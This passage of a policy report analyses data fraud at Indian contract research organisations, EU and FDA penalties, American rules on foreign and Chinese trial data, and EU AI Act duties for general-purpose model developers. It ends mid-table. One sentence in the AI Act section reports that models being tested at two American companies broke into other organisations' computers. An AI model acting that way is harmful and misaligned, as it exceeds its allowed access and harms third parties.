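
GVK called the EMA's decision "unprecedented and highly disproportional." It argued that the ECGs were "check-out" recordings, a safety check on the volunteers, and had no direct bearing on how much of the drug reached the blood. *GVK BIO's Response*, the company's statement on Fierce Biotech, quoted ANSM as agreeing that the ECGs were not essential to showing bioequivalence. ANSM had also advised against extending its findings to the site's blood analysis and statistics.

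GVK also disputed the findings themselves. In Fierce Pharma's *GVK Biosciences Media Update*, the company says it submitted opinions from independent cardiologists that the ECG traces could belong to several people. GVK also says the EMA's committee accepted that the ECGs might not matter to the drug tests but noted that the same employees did other, critical work.

The committee's reasoning is sound, though limited. A regulator reviewing a study was not present when the blood was drawn, so it depends on the honesty of the people who were. The felodipine case involved the blood results, which weakens GVK's claim that the problems were limited to safety checks.

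GVK had a better argument about scale, since the inspectors had looked at only nine trials, but all nine contained false ECGs. If 70% of the site's trials had contained them, the chance of finding them in all nine trials picked at random would have been 0.7⁹, or about 4%. The true share was therefore probably higher, unless ANSM had picked trials it already suspected. This calculation applies only to the ECGs, and nobody published an estimate of how many of GVK's blood results were false. The EMA did not need one, because its approach requires the company to show that a generic is equivalent.

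*EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues* (Mezher, 2015) reports that a recent FDA inspection had not corroborated the French allegations for products sold in the United States. However, *FDA 483* (Global Key Solutions, 2015), an entry in a commercial database of inspection records, describes an FDA visit to GVK's clinical unit in March 2015 that found problems with electronic ECG records and missing information about drug screening.

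### How the penalty reached the CRO

The Commission's decision suspended approvals held by GVK's customers but imposed nothing on GVK itself, which lost money because the customers stopped buying. In Fierce Biotech's *GVK feels the sting after data scandal*, chief executive Manni Kantipudi puts the canceled work at about 500 million rupees ($7.8 million) and says the number of trials had fallen from 15 to 20 a month to six or seven. Business Standard's *We re-do all clinical studies, says GVK Bio* gives a later figure of 600 million rupees and reports that the company offered to repeat all the studies in question.

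The contractor's orders began to fall in August 2014, before the EMA had opened its review. Customers were reacting to the risk that a regulator would reject their data, much as Chinese companies withdrew applications before inspectors arrived. Regulators that control market access can therefore punish a contractor quickly.

It is a blunt one, however, since the customers may have suffered more than GVK did. They faced months without sales of the suspended products, and GVK expected them to need 12 to 15 months to repeat the studies. Some may not have chosen GVK at all, because a company can base its application on a study that another company commissioned, perhaps ten years earlier. Auditing CROs before hiring them does not protect a company against problems in such a study.

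The penalty also applies only to evidence submitted in Europe. ANSM had good reason to doubt the felodipine study in 2013 but could not act on it. A CRO that works only for the American or Indian market can ignore a European suspension unless its own customers or regulators care about it.

GVK recovered. CRISIL, an Indian credit rating agency, later upgraded the company, citing healthy demand from global drug companies for contract research in its *Rating Rationale*. The company has since changed its name to Aragen Life Sciences, as its *Revised Financial Results March 2022* (2022) confirms. By fiscal 2024, Aragen had more than 450 clients and earned about 65% of its revenue from drug discovery, according to CRISIL. That work comes before trials on people and does not depend on bioequivalence data. It is unclear whether the company moved toward drug discovery because of the scandal or because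 it paid better.

### Later cases

Regulators soon found similar problems elsewhere in India. In June 2015, the WHO issued a notice of concern about Quest Life Sciences in Chennai, where more than two-thirds of the ECGs taken before a study of HIV drugs were duplicates with new names and dates, according to Chemistry World's *Import bans and tightened rules pose a significant challenge for companies*. At Semler Research in Bangalore, FDA inspectors found substituted and manipulated volunteer samples. The WHO reported similar concerns, and the EMA opened a review in April 2016, according to ECA Academy's *EMA reviews approvals based on data of Semler Research Centre Private Ltd*. The next year, the EMA recommended suspending medicines tested at two sites of another Indian CRO, Micro Therapeutic Research Labs, according to ECA Academy's *Suspension of medicines due to unreliable studies from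 two research labs*.

Austrian and German inspectors visited Panexcell Clinical Laboratories in Mumbai. CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies* reports that samples supposedly from different patients were exceptionally similar, and that staff had recorded the wrong temperature for a room where they processed samples. The EMA's *Synchron Research Service* mentions irregularities in how Synchron Research Services, a CRO in Ahmedabad, ran its studies, and serious concerns about its quality management, but gives no examples.

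Spanish inspectors visited Synapse Labs in Pune in November 2020 and again in November 2022, according to ECA Academy's *GCP Inspection Reveals Deficiencies at CRO in India*. The EMA's *Synapse* describes irregular study data, poor documentation and inadequate computer systems. In December 2023 the EMA recommended suspending the affected medicines, and it confirmed the recommendation in March 2024. The Commission made it binding that May, 18 months after the second inspection. National regulators could postpone the suspension of critical medicines for up to two years.

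The table compares the outcomes in Europe. The Semler figure is from Citeline's *Semler Dirty Data*, and the Synapse total is from ECA Academy's *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*.

| CRO | Products suspended or recommended for suspension | Products kept because other data existed |
|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences | About 700 forms and strengths | About 300 |
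| Semler | Close to 300 | Not given |
| Panexcell | All those authorized on its studies | None |
| Synchron | Around 100 | Around 20 |
| Synapse Labs | Most of the more than 400 reviewed | A small number |

In 2025 the FDA rejected all laboratory (in vitro) studies from Raptim Research in Mumbai and told the company's customers to repeat them at another organization. Raptim had tested how drugs pass through donated human skin. RAPS's *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO* (2025) describes how, in some of these tests, samples from several donors gave nearly identical results in different studies.

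The American penalty is milder than a European suspension. The FDA changes a generic's rating to "BX," meaning that the data are insufficient to show that it is equivalent to the original. The drug can stay on the market, but it loses its status as a substitute for the brand, and many generics get their sales through that status. After the FDA found problems at Synchron and a second CRO, between 100 and 200 generic applications lost it, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

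### Reactions in India and elsewhere

The Indian government initially fought the EMA's decision on GVK. Taylor (2015), in *Asia Regulatory Roundup*, reports that it threatened to involve the World Trade Organization and asked its diplomats to lobby their contacts. When this failed, it deferred free trade talks with the EU that were due to resume that August after a two-year break. The commerce ministry argued that most of the drugs had been sold in the EU for years without reports of harm, according to Business Standard. ECA Academy's *Data Integrity* criticized India for pressuring the EU instead of taking action against GVK.

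Some Indian observers suspected protectionism. Dinesh Abrol, a researcher in New Delhi, told Chemistry World that Western governments were using regulation to compete, but said that whether they were shielding local companies needed serious investigation. The evidence for protectionism is weak. The products suspended over Semler belonged to companies such as Sandoz, Teva and Sanofi, so European businesses lost sales too. The WHO, which has no drug industry to protect, found some of the same problems. The first of the six CROs on the FDA's list of data integrity notices from 2011 to 2025 was in Houston, although the other five were in India.

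India has since tightened its own rules. CROs have had to register with the national drug regulator since April 1, 2025, almost ten years after the GVK suspensions. An expert panel described by Citeline expected registration to raise standards and restore confidence after the high-profile failures. This suggests that foreign penalties contributed to the change, but the requirement alone does not show that CROs run studies differently. Its effect will depend largely on how often Indian inspectors visit and what they do when they find false data.

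Other regulators sometimes distrust a suspended CRO in their own markets too. *Bioequivalence trials for the approval of generic drugs in Saudi Arabia* examined 51 rejected studies for which the Saudi regulator had given a reason. The paper attributes 21 of the rejections to the research center in its text, but 23 in a table. The reasons included suspension by the EMA or FDA and lack of Saudi accreditation, so it is unknown how many of these rejections followed a foreign decision.

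Regulators in Europe and elsewhere influence one another. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2022) reports that the FDA stopped accepting Synchron's data the year before the EMA acted. The EMA's review of Semler followed American and WHO inspections, and the FDA also rejected Synapse's data. When regulators follow one another like this, a CRO that loses Europe's trust may also lose several other markets, making the penalty much larger than the loss of its European business.

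A record of inspections can be an asset to a CRO that passes them. CARE Ratings' *Veeda Clinical Research Limited* (2025) lists visits to this Indian CRO by regulators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil and India, as well as the EMA and WHO, and describes a global customer base. Like hospitals in a multinational trial, the company has a reason to follow the strictest regulator because it serves so many markets.

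It is harder to tell whether drug companies now supervise their CROs more closely. Semler's customers included large companies that could easily afford auditors, and they still relied on data that regulators rejected. Most medicines in the later cases also lacked adequate supporting data from another source. Customers may therefore have learned little from GVK, but many of the studies may predate 2015, and repeating a finished study as a precaution would be expensive.

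### Did the penalties deter other CROs?

Regulators kept finding false or unreliable data for more than a decade, which is hard to reconcile with a strong deterrent. GVK's falsifications came before any European suspension, so they can't show whether suspensions work. Raptim's case is better evidence. Citeline's *US FDA Finds ‘Significant’ Data Integrity Breaches In CRO Raptim Studies* dates the suspect studies to 2019–2023, after every CRO in India had had time to hear about GVK and Semler. Raptim's managers either did not know what was happening in their laboratory or were not deterred enough to stop it.

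A handful of cases cannot show how common such conduct is, because regulators do not choose all their targets at random. The EMA's *CHAPTER 2*, an account of its work in 2025, describes routine inspections of the CROs that companies use most often for bioequivalence trials. A separate program combines risk factors with a random element, and the EMA's committees can also request an inspection when an application worries them. The GVK case started with a whistleblower. German and Dutch inspectors found problems at Alkem Laboratories' site in Taloja during a routine evaluation in March 2015, according to ECA Academy's *EMA is starting a review concerning studies at Alkem, India*.

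The cases could be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. If 10 of 100 CROs falsify data, and inspectors following up tips visit ten CROs and catch six, the failure rate among inspected CROs is 60%, six times the true rate. If the number of dishonest CROs then falls to eight, but inspectors visit 20 and catch seven, the number of cases rises even though conduct has improved. This could easily happen, since the number of good clinical practice inspections that the EMA reported rose by 26% in 2025.

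An FDA official quoted by RAPS called data integrity problems uncommon compared with the number of generic applications approved and marketed each year. That is probably true of the problems regulators detect. It took a whistleblower and two inspections to uncover GVK's false ECGs, which went back at least five years, so other problems have probably gone undetected. As with Chinese trials, only repeated inspections of a random sample could show whether conduct is improving.

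CROs may also have less incentive to comply than one would expect from the number of suspended products. If a CRO had a 2% chance each year of losing the $7.8 million that GVK first reported, its expected loss would be $156,000 a year. An unscrupulous owner might save more than that by cutting corners. The CRO's customers have far more at stake, but between audits they see only what the CRO shows them.

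The people who falsify records may not consider these costs. The EMA official's letter described GVK staff who did not understand why reliable data mattered or what consequences their actions might have. A technician who copies an ECG saves only a few minutes and does not own the company that will lose the contracts. The threat of a suspension can influence that technician only if managers respond to it with training, supervision and checks that would catch a copied trace before an inspector does.

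## American rules for drug trials run abroad

Like the European regulators in the Indian cases, the FDA can influence a hospital in Lima or Beijing by refusing to count a trial it does not trust. In 2026 the agency threatened to do this more often, and some members of Congress wanted to exclude Chinese trial data altogether.

### When the FDA accepts a foreign trial

In the United States, a company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA before it gives an unapproved drug to people. The application includes the trial protocol and details of who will run the trial, and the FDA has 30 days to decide whether the risk to patients is unreasonable. Legally, an IND is an exemption from a federal ban on moving unapproved drugs between states. *Challenges to FDA’s Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the Department of Health and Human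 Services' Office of Inspector General, explains that this ban does not extend to other countries. A trial held entirely abroad therefore needs no IND, although many sponsors file one anyway.

If the sponsor of a foreign trial does not file an investigational new drug application (IND) for it, 21 CFR 312.120 determines whether the FDA will accept the results in support of a later IND or an application for approval. The trial must be well designed, well conducted and compliant with good clinical practice (GCP). An independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it starts and keep reviewing it, and patients must freely give informed consent, with a narrow exception for life-threatening emergencies. The FDA must also be able to check the data through an on-site inspection if it considers one necessary.

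FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008), the notice that introduced the current rule, explains that a trial run according to the ICH guideline E6 meets the good clinical practice condition. The sponsor must support a claim that it followed E6 by describing the facilities, how doctors obtained consent, what patients received for taking part, and how it monitored the trial. If a foreign law forbids the sponsor from disclosing patients' records, the sponsor and the FDA must agree on another way to check the data.

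The FDA does not count a trial that fails these conditions as evidence for the drug. The sponsor must still submit the results, and the FDA still examines them, because they may reveal a danger.

An obvious weakness of the rule is that the FDA may not hear of a trial run without an IND until the sponsor submits the results. By then, as Bollyky points out, any harm to patients is irreversible. Under an IND, the FDA can stop a trial before anyone takes the drug.

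### Why the FDA dropped the Declaration of Helsinki

Until October 2008, a foreign trial without an IND had to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or local law, whichever protected patients better. The FDA replaced this rule with the GCP condition. It argued that GCP gave more detail on monitoring and data quality, and that the World Medical Association could rewrite the declaration without the FDA's agreement.

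The association had already done so in a way the US government disliked. Under the 2000 version, researchers should test a new treatment against the best existing one, and use a placebo only when no proven treatment exists. After the trial, every patient who took part should have access to the best treatment the trial identified. The FDA considered the first provision inconsistent with American law on trial design and the second a matter of health policy outside its mission.

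Several of the 32 comments on the proposal supported the change, but others objected strongly. Critics pointed out that 82 national medical associations supported the declaration, while regulators and drug companies from three rich regions had written E6. They feared for patients in poor countries, and some asked the FDA to require compliance with both documents. In its *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki*, the consumer group Public Citizen accused the agency of pursuing a long-held goal of weakening the declaration. The criticism continued after the FDA published the final rule, according to *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* (2008).

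The FDA had a reasonable case for not tying its regulations to a document that others could change, and it left E6 out of the rule for the same reason. Its reasons for not keeping the 1989 text alongside GCP were less convincing. They were mainly that an outdated version would confuse sponsors and that GCP already protected patients. The change also removed the reference to local law. The FDA noted that sponsors must obey local law anyway, but the old rule gave them a second reason to do so where the local regulator rarely enforces it.

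The new rule probably changed little in practice. The FDA consulted seven companies that had submitted foreign trials without INDs, and all said they already followed GCP, often because they planned to seek approval in several countries. They expected the extra paperwork to take 18 to 32 hours per trial. At the FDA's estimates of 575 such trials a year and about $30 an hour, the higher figure comes to only about $550,000 a year for the whole industry. The evidence is weak because only seven companies answered and they were describing their own conduct, but their answers fit the way E6 had already spread.

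### How trials moved abroad

The FDA was already accepting foreign trials under its old rule before the 2008 rule replaced it. The number of foreign investigators doing drug research under INDs rose from 41 in 1980 to 271 in 1990 and 4,458 in 1999. Bollyky argues that the 2008 rule opened the door to foreign trials, but at most it made an established practice easier.

The inspector general's report describes the result in the most detail. It covers the drugs and biologics (such as vaccines) that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008.

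| | Drugs | Biologics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with some foreign data | 86% | 40% | 80% |
| Trial participants outside the US | 57% | 87% | 78% |
| Trial sites outside the US | 55% | 50% | 54% |

A few huge trials inflate the often-quoted 78%. Without one trial in Sweden that enrolled almost 83,000 people, the share would have been about 69%. The figure for drugs alone, 57%, is a better guide to an ordinary trial.

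Companies ran trials abroad because trials cost less in some countries and a larger pool of patients let sponsors finish large trials sooner. Patients who had not yet received other treatments were especially useful. Some governments also required local trials before approving a drug, and some of the drugs tested abroad came from foreign companies.

Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites, so most of this research had not gone to countries with weak regulators. Central and South America had 7% of the foreign sites but 26% of the foreign participants. The average site there therefore had many more participants, and a problem at one hospital could affect many more people.

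More recently, early trials have moved to China, where Bollyky estimates they run three to five times faster than in the United States. BioSpace, citing the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that China had overtaken the United States in newly registered trials by 2020.

### How often the FDA inspects

For the products approved in fiscal year 2008, the FDA had inspected 45 of 6,485 foreign trial sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 American ones (1.9%). It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved. Peru had more than 13,000 participants, the fourth-largest number of any country, but no inspections. Writing for Public Citizen, Wolfe (2010) argued in *Foreign Clinical Trials for U.S. Drugs Present Significant Threat to Test Subjects* that this gap in inspections endangered both patients and data.

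These rates look negligible to a hospital, but less so to a sponsor. If each foreign site has a 0.7% chance of an inspection, independently of the others, a sponsor with 50 foreign sites has about a 30% chance that the FDA will visit at least one. With 50 American sites, the chance is about 62%. The threat of inspection therefore gives sponsors much more reason to care about the rules than it gives hospitals. Its effect on a distant hospital depends largely on how closely the sponsor monitors that hospital.

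More recent figures show a bigger gap. Bollyky cites a study of 2,732 GCP inspections between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 2,541 (93%) were in the United States and only 20 in China. Foreign sites received 7% of these inspections, compared with 31% in the inspector general's sample. The two studies may not have counted the same kinds of inspection, so the difference does not prove that the foreign share fell. The later figures also omit the number of sites in each country, which is needed to calculate a site's chance of being inspected.

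Bollyky adds that it is unclear how many foreign CROs the FDA has inspected, if any. The FDA has inspected at least two, GVK and Semler in India, but those cases concerned tests of generics. They are little evidence of how often it inspects CROs that run trials of new drugs.

### What distance can hide

SOMO's *Putting Contract Research Organisations on the Radar* examined trials that drug companies had outsourced to CROs in India, Argentina, Brazil and Peru. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, found that the companies had elaborate systems for supervising their contractors. However, it could not independently verify that these systems worked, and local experts, officials and trial staff still had serious concerns about how trials were run. The study was exploratory, and SOMO could only partly answer its main questions because the industry was secretive. The findings are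 stronger evidence that outsiders cannot check the companies' supervision than that the supervision fails.

BioSpace reports that patients recently died in three gene therapy trials in China. In a letter to the FDA in August 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar and Ben Cline wrote that two of the patients were children, and that researchers concealed one child's death and published their findings without mentioning it. In another case, the FDA reportedly cleared the therapy for American trials before the company had publicly reported the death.

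Experimental gene therapy is dangerous anywhere, so a death does not by itself show that a trial was badly run. The FDA may also have known more than the public, because a sponsor must summarize in its IND what happened to people who received the drug earlier. But the agency depends on the sponsor for that summary, so if researchers hide a death from the sponsor too, the FDA may approve the next trial without knowing about it.

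### The FDA's warning in September 2026

The FDA responded with *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), a statement by four senior officials. They wrote that the agency must be able to validate data before relying on it, whether the trial took place in "Boston or Beijing." They acknowledged that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, especially without notice. BioSpace reports that they advised sponsors to reconsider plans that depend on sites the FDA has been unable to inspect.

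The FDA has been able to refuse such data since 2008, so this was a warning about enforcement rather than a new rule. According to *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin, the agency will inspect more foreign sites, including those of Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. It will also revise how it selects sites and publish more about what inspectors find and where they are refused access. An FDA representative told BioSpace that the agency had added inspectors in China and elsewhere and was considering remote checks.

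Publishing the names of hospitals that refuse inspections could influence hospitals the FDA cannot punish directly, because a sponsor choosing between two hospitals in the same city would have good reason to avoid one that had refused.

The officials insisted that the policy was "not protectionism," but the representative also described it as part of an effort to bring early trials back to the United States by preventing sponsors from cutting corners abroad. A policy can both improve foreign trials and bring trials back, but one meant only to improve them would succeed even if none returned.

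The FDA still accepts Chinese data. In April 2025 it approved the drug penpulimab based partly on a trial conducted only in China, after inspecting three of the trial's investigators. But Bollyky notes that the agency's cancer drug advisers rejected relying on data from China alone in another application.

### Congress and Chinese data

In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed a much stricter policy. When a company files an investigational new drug (IND) application, the committee wanted to stop the FDA from "accepting, reviewing, or considering" any clinical data that hospitals in four countries had produced: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* explains that this language is in the report accompanying a spending bill, not in the bill. It would have no legal force even if Congress passed the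 bill, though agencies often consider the wishes of the committee that funds them.

Current rules require a sponsor to tell the FDA about earlier human experience with a drug, wherever it occurred. The proposal has a serious flaw, because if a Chinese trial found that a drug damaged the liver and the FDA were forbidden to consider the data, it might let Americans take the drug without that warning. Under the existing rule, the FDA does not count a bad trial as support for a drug but still examines it for dangers. The proposal is also incomplete, since it does not mention data submitted with an application for final approval.

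Moolenaar and Cline suggested a different test in their August letter, under which the FDA would refuse Chinese data unless it had inspected the site within the previous 12 months. The 20 inspections in Bollyky's figures amount to fewer than three a year. Unless the FDA greatly increased that number, the test would in practice work much like a ban.

### The allegation about a military hospital

Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China, which released the report *Prescription America* on November 23, 2026. The committee's *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) announced an excerpt about the 5th Medical Center of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in Beijing. According to IANS's *US House panel seeks curbs on Chinese drug-trial data* (2026), the committee alleges that an investigator there obstructed FDA inspections in 2021 and 2024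 by requiring inspectors to recognize China's claim to Taiwan.

The FDA's September statement makes the allegation more plausible. Goodwin reports that it mentions sites that allow access only if inspectors "attest" to geopolitical principles unrelated to their work. But the FDA did not link this remark to any hospital, and IANS's article includes no reply from the hospital or the Chinese government. If the committee is right, the FDA could not check the hospital's data. That is enough to refuse the data under the existing rule, but it would not show that they were false.

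BioCentury argues in *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) that the committee's concerns about consent rest on little evidence and are not unique to China. The article appeared five months before the committee's report, so it does not address the alleged obstruction.

The committee recommended that the FDA stop accepting results from Chinese military hospitals and from Xinjiang, the region where China has persecuted the Uyghurs. Some companies have acted without a law requiring them to. In June, the Select Committee on the CCP reported that Pfizer had sponsored at least six trials that included hospitals in Xinjiang (*Select Committee Launches Investigation into Pfizer’s China Work*, 2026). By November, according to the committee, Pfizer, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb, Lilly and Merck had all ruled out future trials in Xinjiang and at Chinese military hospitals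 (*Select Committee Investigation*, 2026). These commitments do not mean that the companies are leaving China, but they suggest that political pressure on a few large sponsors can change where research happens within months.

### Rules that remove suppliers

The GCP condition is meant to control how foreign hospitals behave, while several newer American measures are intended to stop companies from using certain suppliers at all.

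The BIOSECURE Act works through government purchasing. Federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from listed "companies of concern," or hire contractors that use them for the federal work. The first list is due on December 18, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy*. Companies are already reassessing their suppliers, partly because the government recently added WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contractor, to a separate list of companies it links to China's military. Replacing such suppliers would be difficult, since 79% of drug companies in an industry survey cited by Bollyky used WuXi or another Chinese contractor.

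The Justice Department has also restricted transfers of Americans' health, biometric and genetic data to six countries, including China and Russia. Its rule exempts trials regulated by the FDA. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Targets Gene Editing Clinical Trials in China and other “Hostile Countries”* (2025) explains that the FDA criticized this exemption in June 2025 and halted new trials that send American patients' cells to "hostile countries" for genetic engineering. The agency cited growing evidence that some researchers had not told patients where their cells were going. The FDA already regulated these trials, so its oversight had evidently not ensured proper consent.

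In October 2026 the government also banned imports from three companies in the Chinese genomics group BGI, citing ties to forced labor, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a foreign supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 312.120 | In force | Follow GCP and admit inspectors |
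| Refusal of Chinese data without an inspection in the past 12 months | Request by two congressmen | Admit inspectors, if the FDA sends any |
| Exclusion of IND data from four countries | Nonbinding committee language | Nothing at its present site |
| BIOSECURE Act | Law; first list due December 18 | Challenge its listing |
| Justice Department data rule | In force | Work on exempt trials |
| FDA halt on sending cells abroad | Announced June 2025; scope unclear | Process the cells in an acceptable country |
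| Import ban on BGI companies | In force | Challenge its listing |

Better conduct can keep a supplier in the chain only under the first two. Perfect records don't help a Chinese laboratory that American rules exclude because of its owner or location. Once it loses its American customers, it has less reason to follow American standards or admit American inspectors. Exclusion may therefore protect Americans' data but make research less safe for patients who remain in Chinese trials.

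The case for exclusion is strongest where good conduct cannot remove the risk. A laboratory that follows its contract may still have to hand over genetic data if its government demands it. Bollyky also worries that China could cut off medicines on which Americans depend, which hospital inspections would not prevent. These arguments apply better to genetic data and essential drugs than to the results of an ordinary trial, which the sponsor has to send to the FDA anyway.

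China could also prevent its hospitals from complying with American rules, even if they were willing to. Greenberg Traurig describes Chinese controls on genetic resources, data exports and foreign investment, and Goodwin reports that many sponsors are asking whether China might restrict FDA inspections. If it did, the FDA could no longer validate the data, and the hospitals would lose their American customers.

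### Do strict rules push research abroad?

If strict American rules drive trials overseas, each new safeguard at home could leave more patients under weaker protection elsewhere. Bollyky gives this some support by attributing China's advantage in early trials partly to faster approval, and a sponsor can later use the results in an American investigational new drug (IND) application.

But several facts suggest that rules only partly explain why sponsors moved trials abroad. Much of the early growth was in trials run under INDs, whose sponsors still accepted American oversight. The FDA's rough estimates for the late 1990s imply about 1,140 trials a year with foreign sites under INDs, compared with 575 foreign trials without them. Most of the foreign sites in the 2008 data were in Western Europe, which has strict rules of its own. The FDA's 30-day review is also too short to explain much of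 the difference in speed, although preparing for it may take far longer.

"Rules" can also refer to either paperwork or protections for patients. Australia lets some early trials begin after a simple notification, but it still requires ethics approval and allows inspections. A sponsor that goes there may be avoiding paperwork without seeking weaker protection for patients. If the United States excluded Chinese data and the affected trials moved to Australia, this would suggest that speed or cost had mattered more than lax oversight. If sponsors instead chose countries with few inspections, lax oversight would be the more likely reason.

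Planned American reforms could provide further evidence. The FDA has proposed a 50% discount on the application fee for drugs with at least one Phase 1 trial based in the United States after October 1, 2027. This would change the cost of an American trial but not its rules. Sponsors might ignore the discount, however, because most drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach an application for approval. A separate pilot would speed up INDs at selected research institutions, which researchers could compare with similar institutions that were not selected. That comparison would be imperfect because the FDA may select institutions that were already attracting more trials.

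The larger difficulty is separating the effects of policies that are changing at the same time. New tariffs on patented drugs, the BIOSECURE list and the threat to Chinese data all encourage companies to move work back to the United States, so a rise in American trials in 2027 would not show which policy had caused it. The June 2025 halt on sending cells abroad may be easier to study because it affected only certain therapies. Researchers could compare the later choices of the companies making those therapies with the choices of companies that are developing similar treatments but never sent American cells to China.

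It would also be much clearer what sponsors gain by running trials abroad if they published how long the same protocol spent in regulatory review, ethics review, contract negotiations and recruitment in each country. If an American trial takes ten months longer than a Chinese one, and seven of those extra months are spent finding patients, even abolishing the IND would leave most of the gap.

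## The EU AI Act and the companies that build general-purpose models

A company can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU without prior approval. The AI Act sets duties for the company, and the European Commission can investigate and fine it afterwards if it neglects them. The Commission therefore lacks the power to withhold approval that European drug regulators used against the customers of Indian CROs. Its influence on foreign developers depends largely on whether they can limit their compliance to Europe and how seriously they take the threat of a fine.

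### Whom the Act covers outside Europe

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products, which the Act calls AI systems. Under Article 2, a company that puts a model or a system on the EU market must comply with the Act regardless of where it is based. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the EU kept this rule when it amended the Act in July 2026.

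Article 2 also covers a company outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of its AI system. An Indian firm that ranks job applicants for a German employer could fall under the Act even if its software never leaves India. This provision applies to AI systems, not the models behind them, so a model provider has duties only if its model is on the EU market.

A developer can avoid those duties by refusing to sell in the EU, but another company may then become responsible for them. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and a vendor still builds the model into a product it sells there, the vendor counts as the model's provider and must document a model it did not train. A vendor that adjusts a model becomes its provider only if the adjustment takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

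The Act does not apply to AI models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university's model for predicting protein shapes could qualify. A commercial chatbot built for general use does not become exempt just because a scientist uses it.

Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It attracted little attention until the summer of 2026, when models being tested at two American companies broke into other organizations' computers.

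### What model providers owe

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model is among the most advanced.

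Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers. The risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model, according to a Commission press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

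The duty to inform other companies matters most in a supply chain. An annex to the Act lists what the provider must hand over, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The information should help a vendor understand what the model can and cannot do, but the provider may protect its trade secrets.

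It is less clear whether a vendor with no European business can demand this information. Developers owe this duty to "providers of AI systems," and the Act defines a provider partly by whether it puts a product on the EU market or into use there. In the drug trial described at the start of this report, the Canadian firm that extracts data for a Brazilian hospital might have no right to the documents, even though the American developer has already written them for European customers. In practice, the developer may publish them for everyone, because a separate system for Europeans would not save it any money.

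### Which rules the EU delayed

The duties of model providers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, the law firm Sorainen reports. Some press accounts, including Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, still give the old date.

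In the amending law, the EU says it made the changes because technical standards were late, national governments were slow to prepare, and the compliance burden was heavier than expected. It also weakened a rule on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that employees understood AI well enough for their work, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. A multinational that rewrote its worldwide training policy for the 2024 text may now be doing more than the EU requires.

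### Who signed the Code of Practice

Under Article 55, developers must work out for themselves how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork than other methods require.

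Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. The Commission's list now names 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission does not explain the smaller number, but the best-known American signatories are still on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

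Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta and the main Chinese developers are still not on the list of signatories, but the Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU. Refusing the Code changes how a company proves its compliance, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies the law affects.

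Even a company that signed every chapter may not have changed much. The Commission describes the safety chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices," and several large developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before the Act applied. The chapter may have made those companies test more thoroughly or report more to regulators, but their existing procedures probably also influenced the European text.

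### What companies have published

The training-data summaries are the easiest part of the Act to check from outside, because the law requires providers to publish them. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for them just after enforcement began. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries, of which the lab graded 38. Most earned a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness.

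| Developer | Code of Practice | What the lab found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | Separate summaries for related models; vague about when it collected data |
| Google | Signed in full | One summary for a whole family of models |
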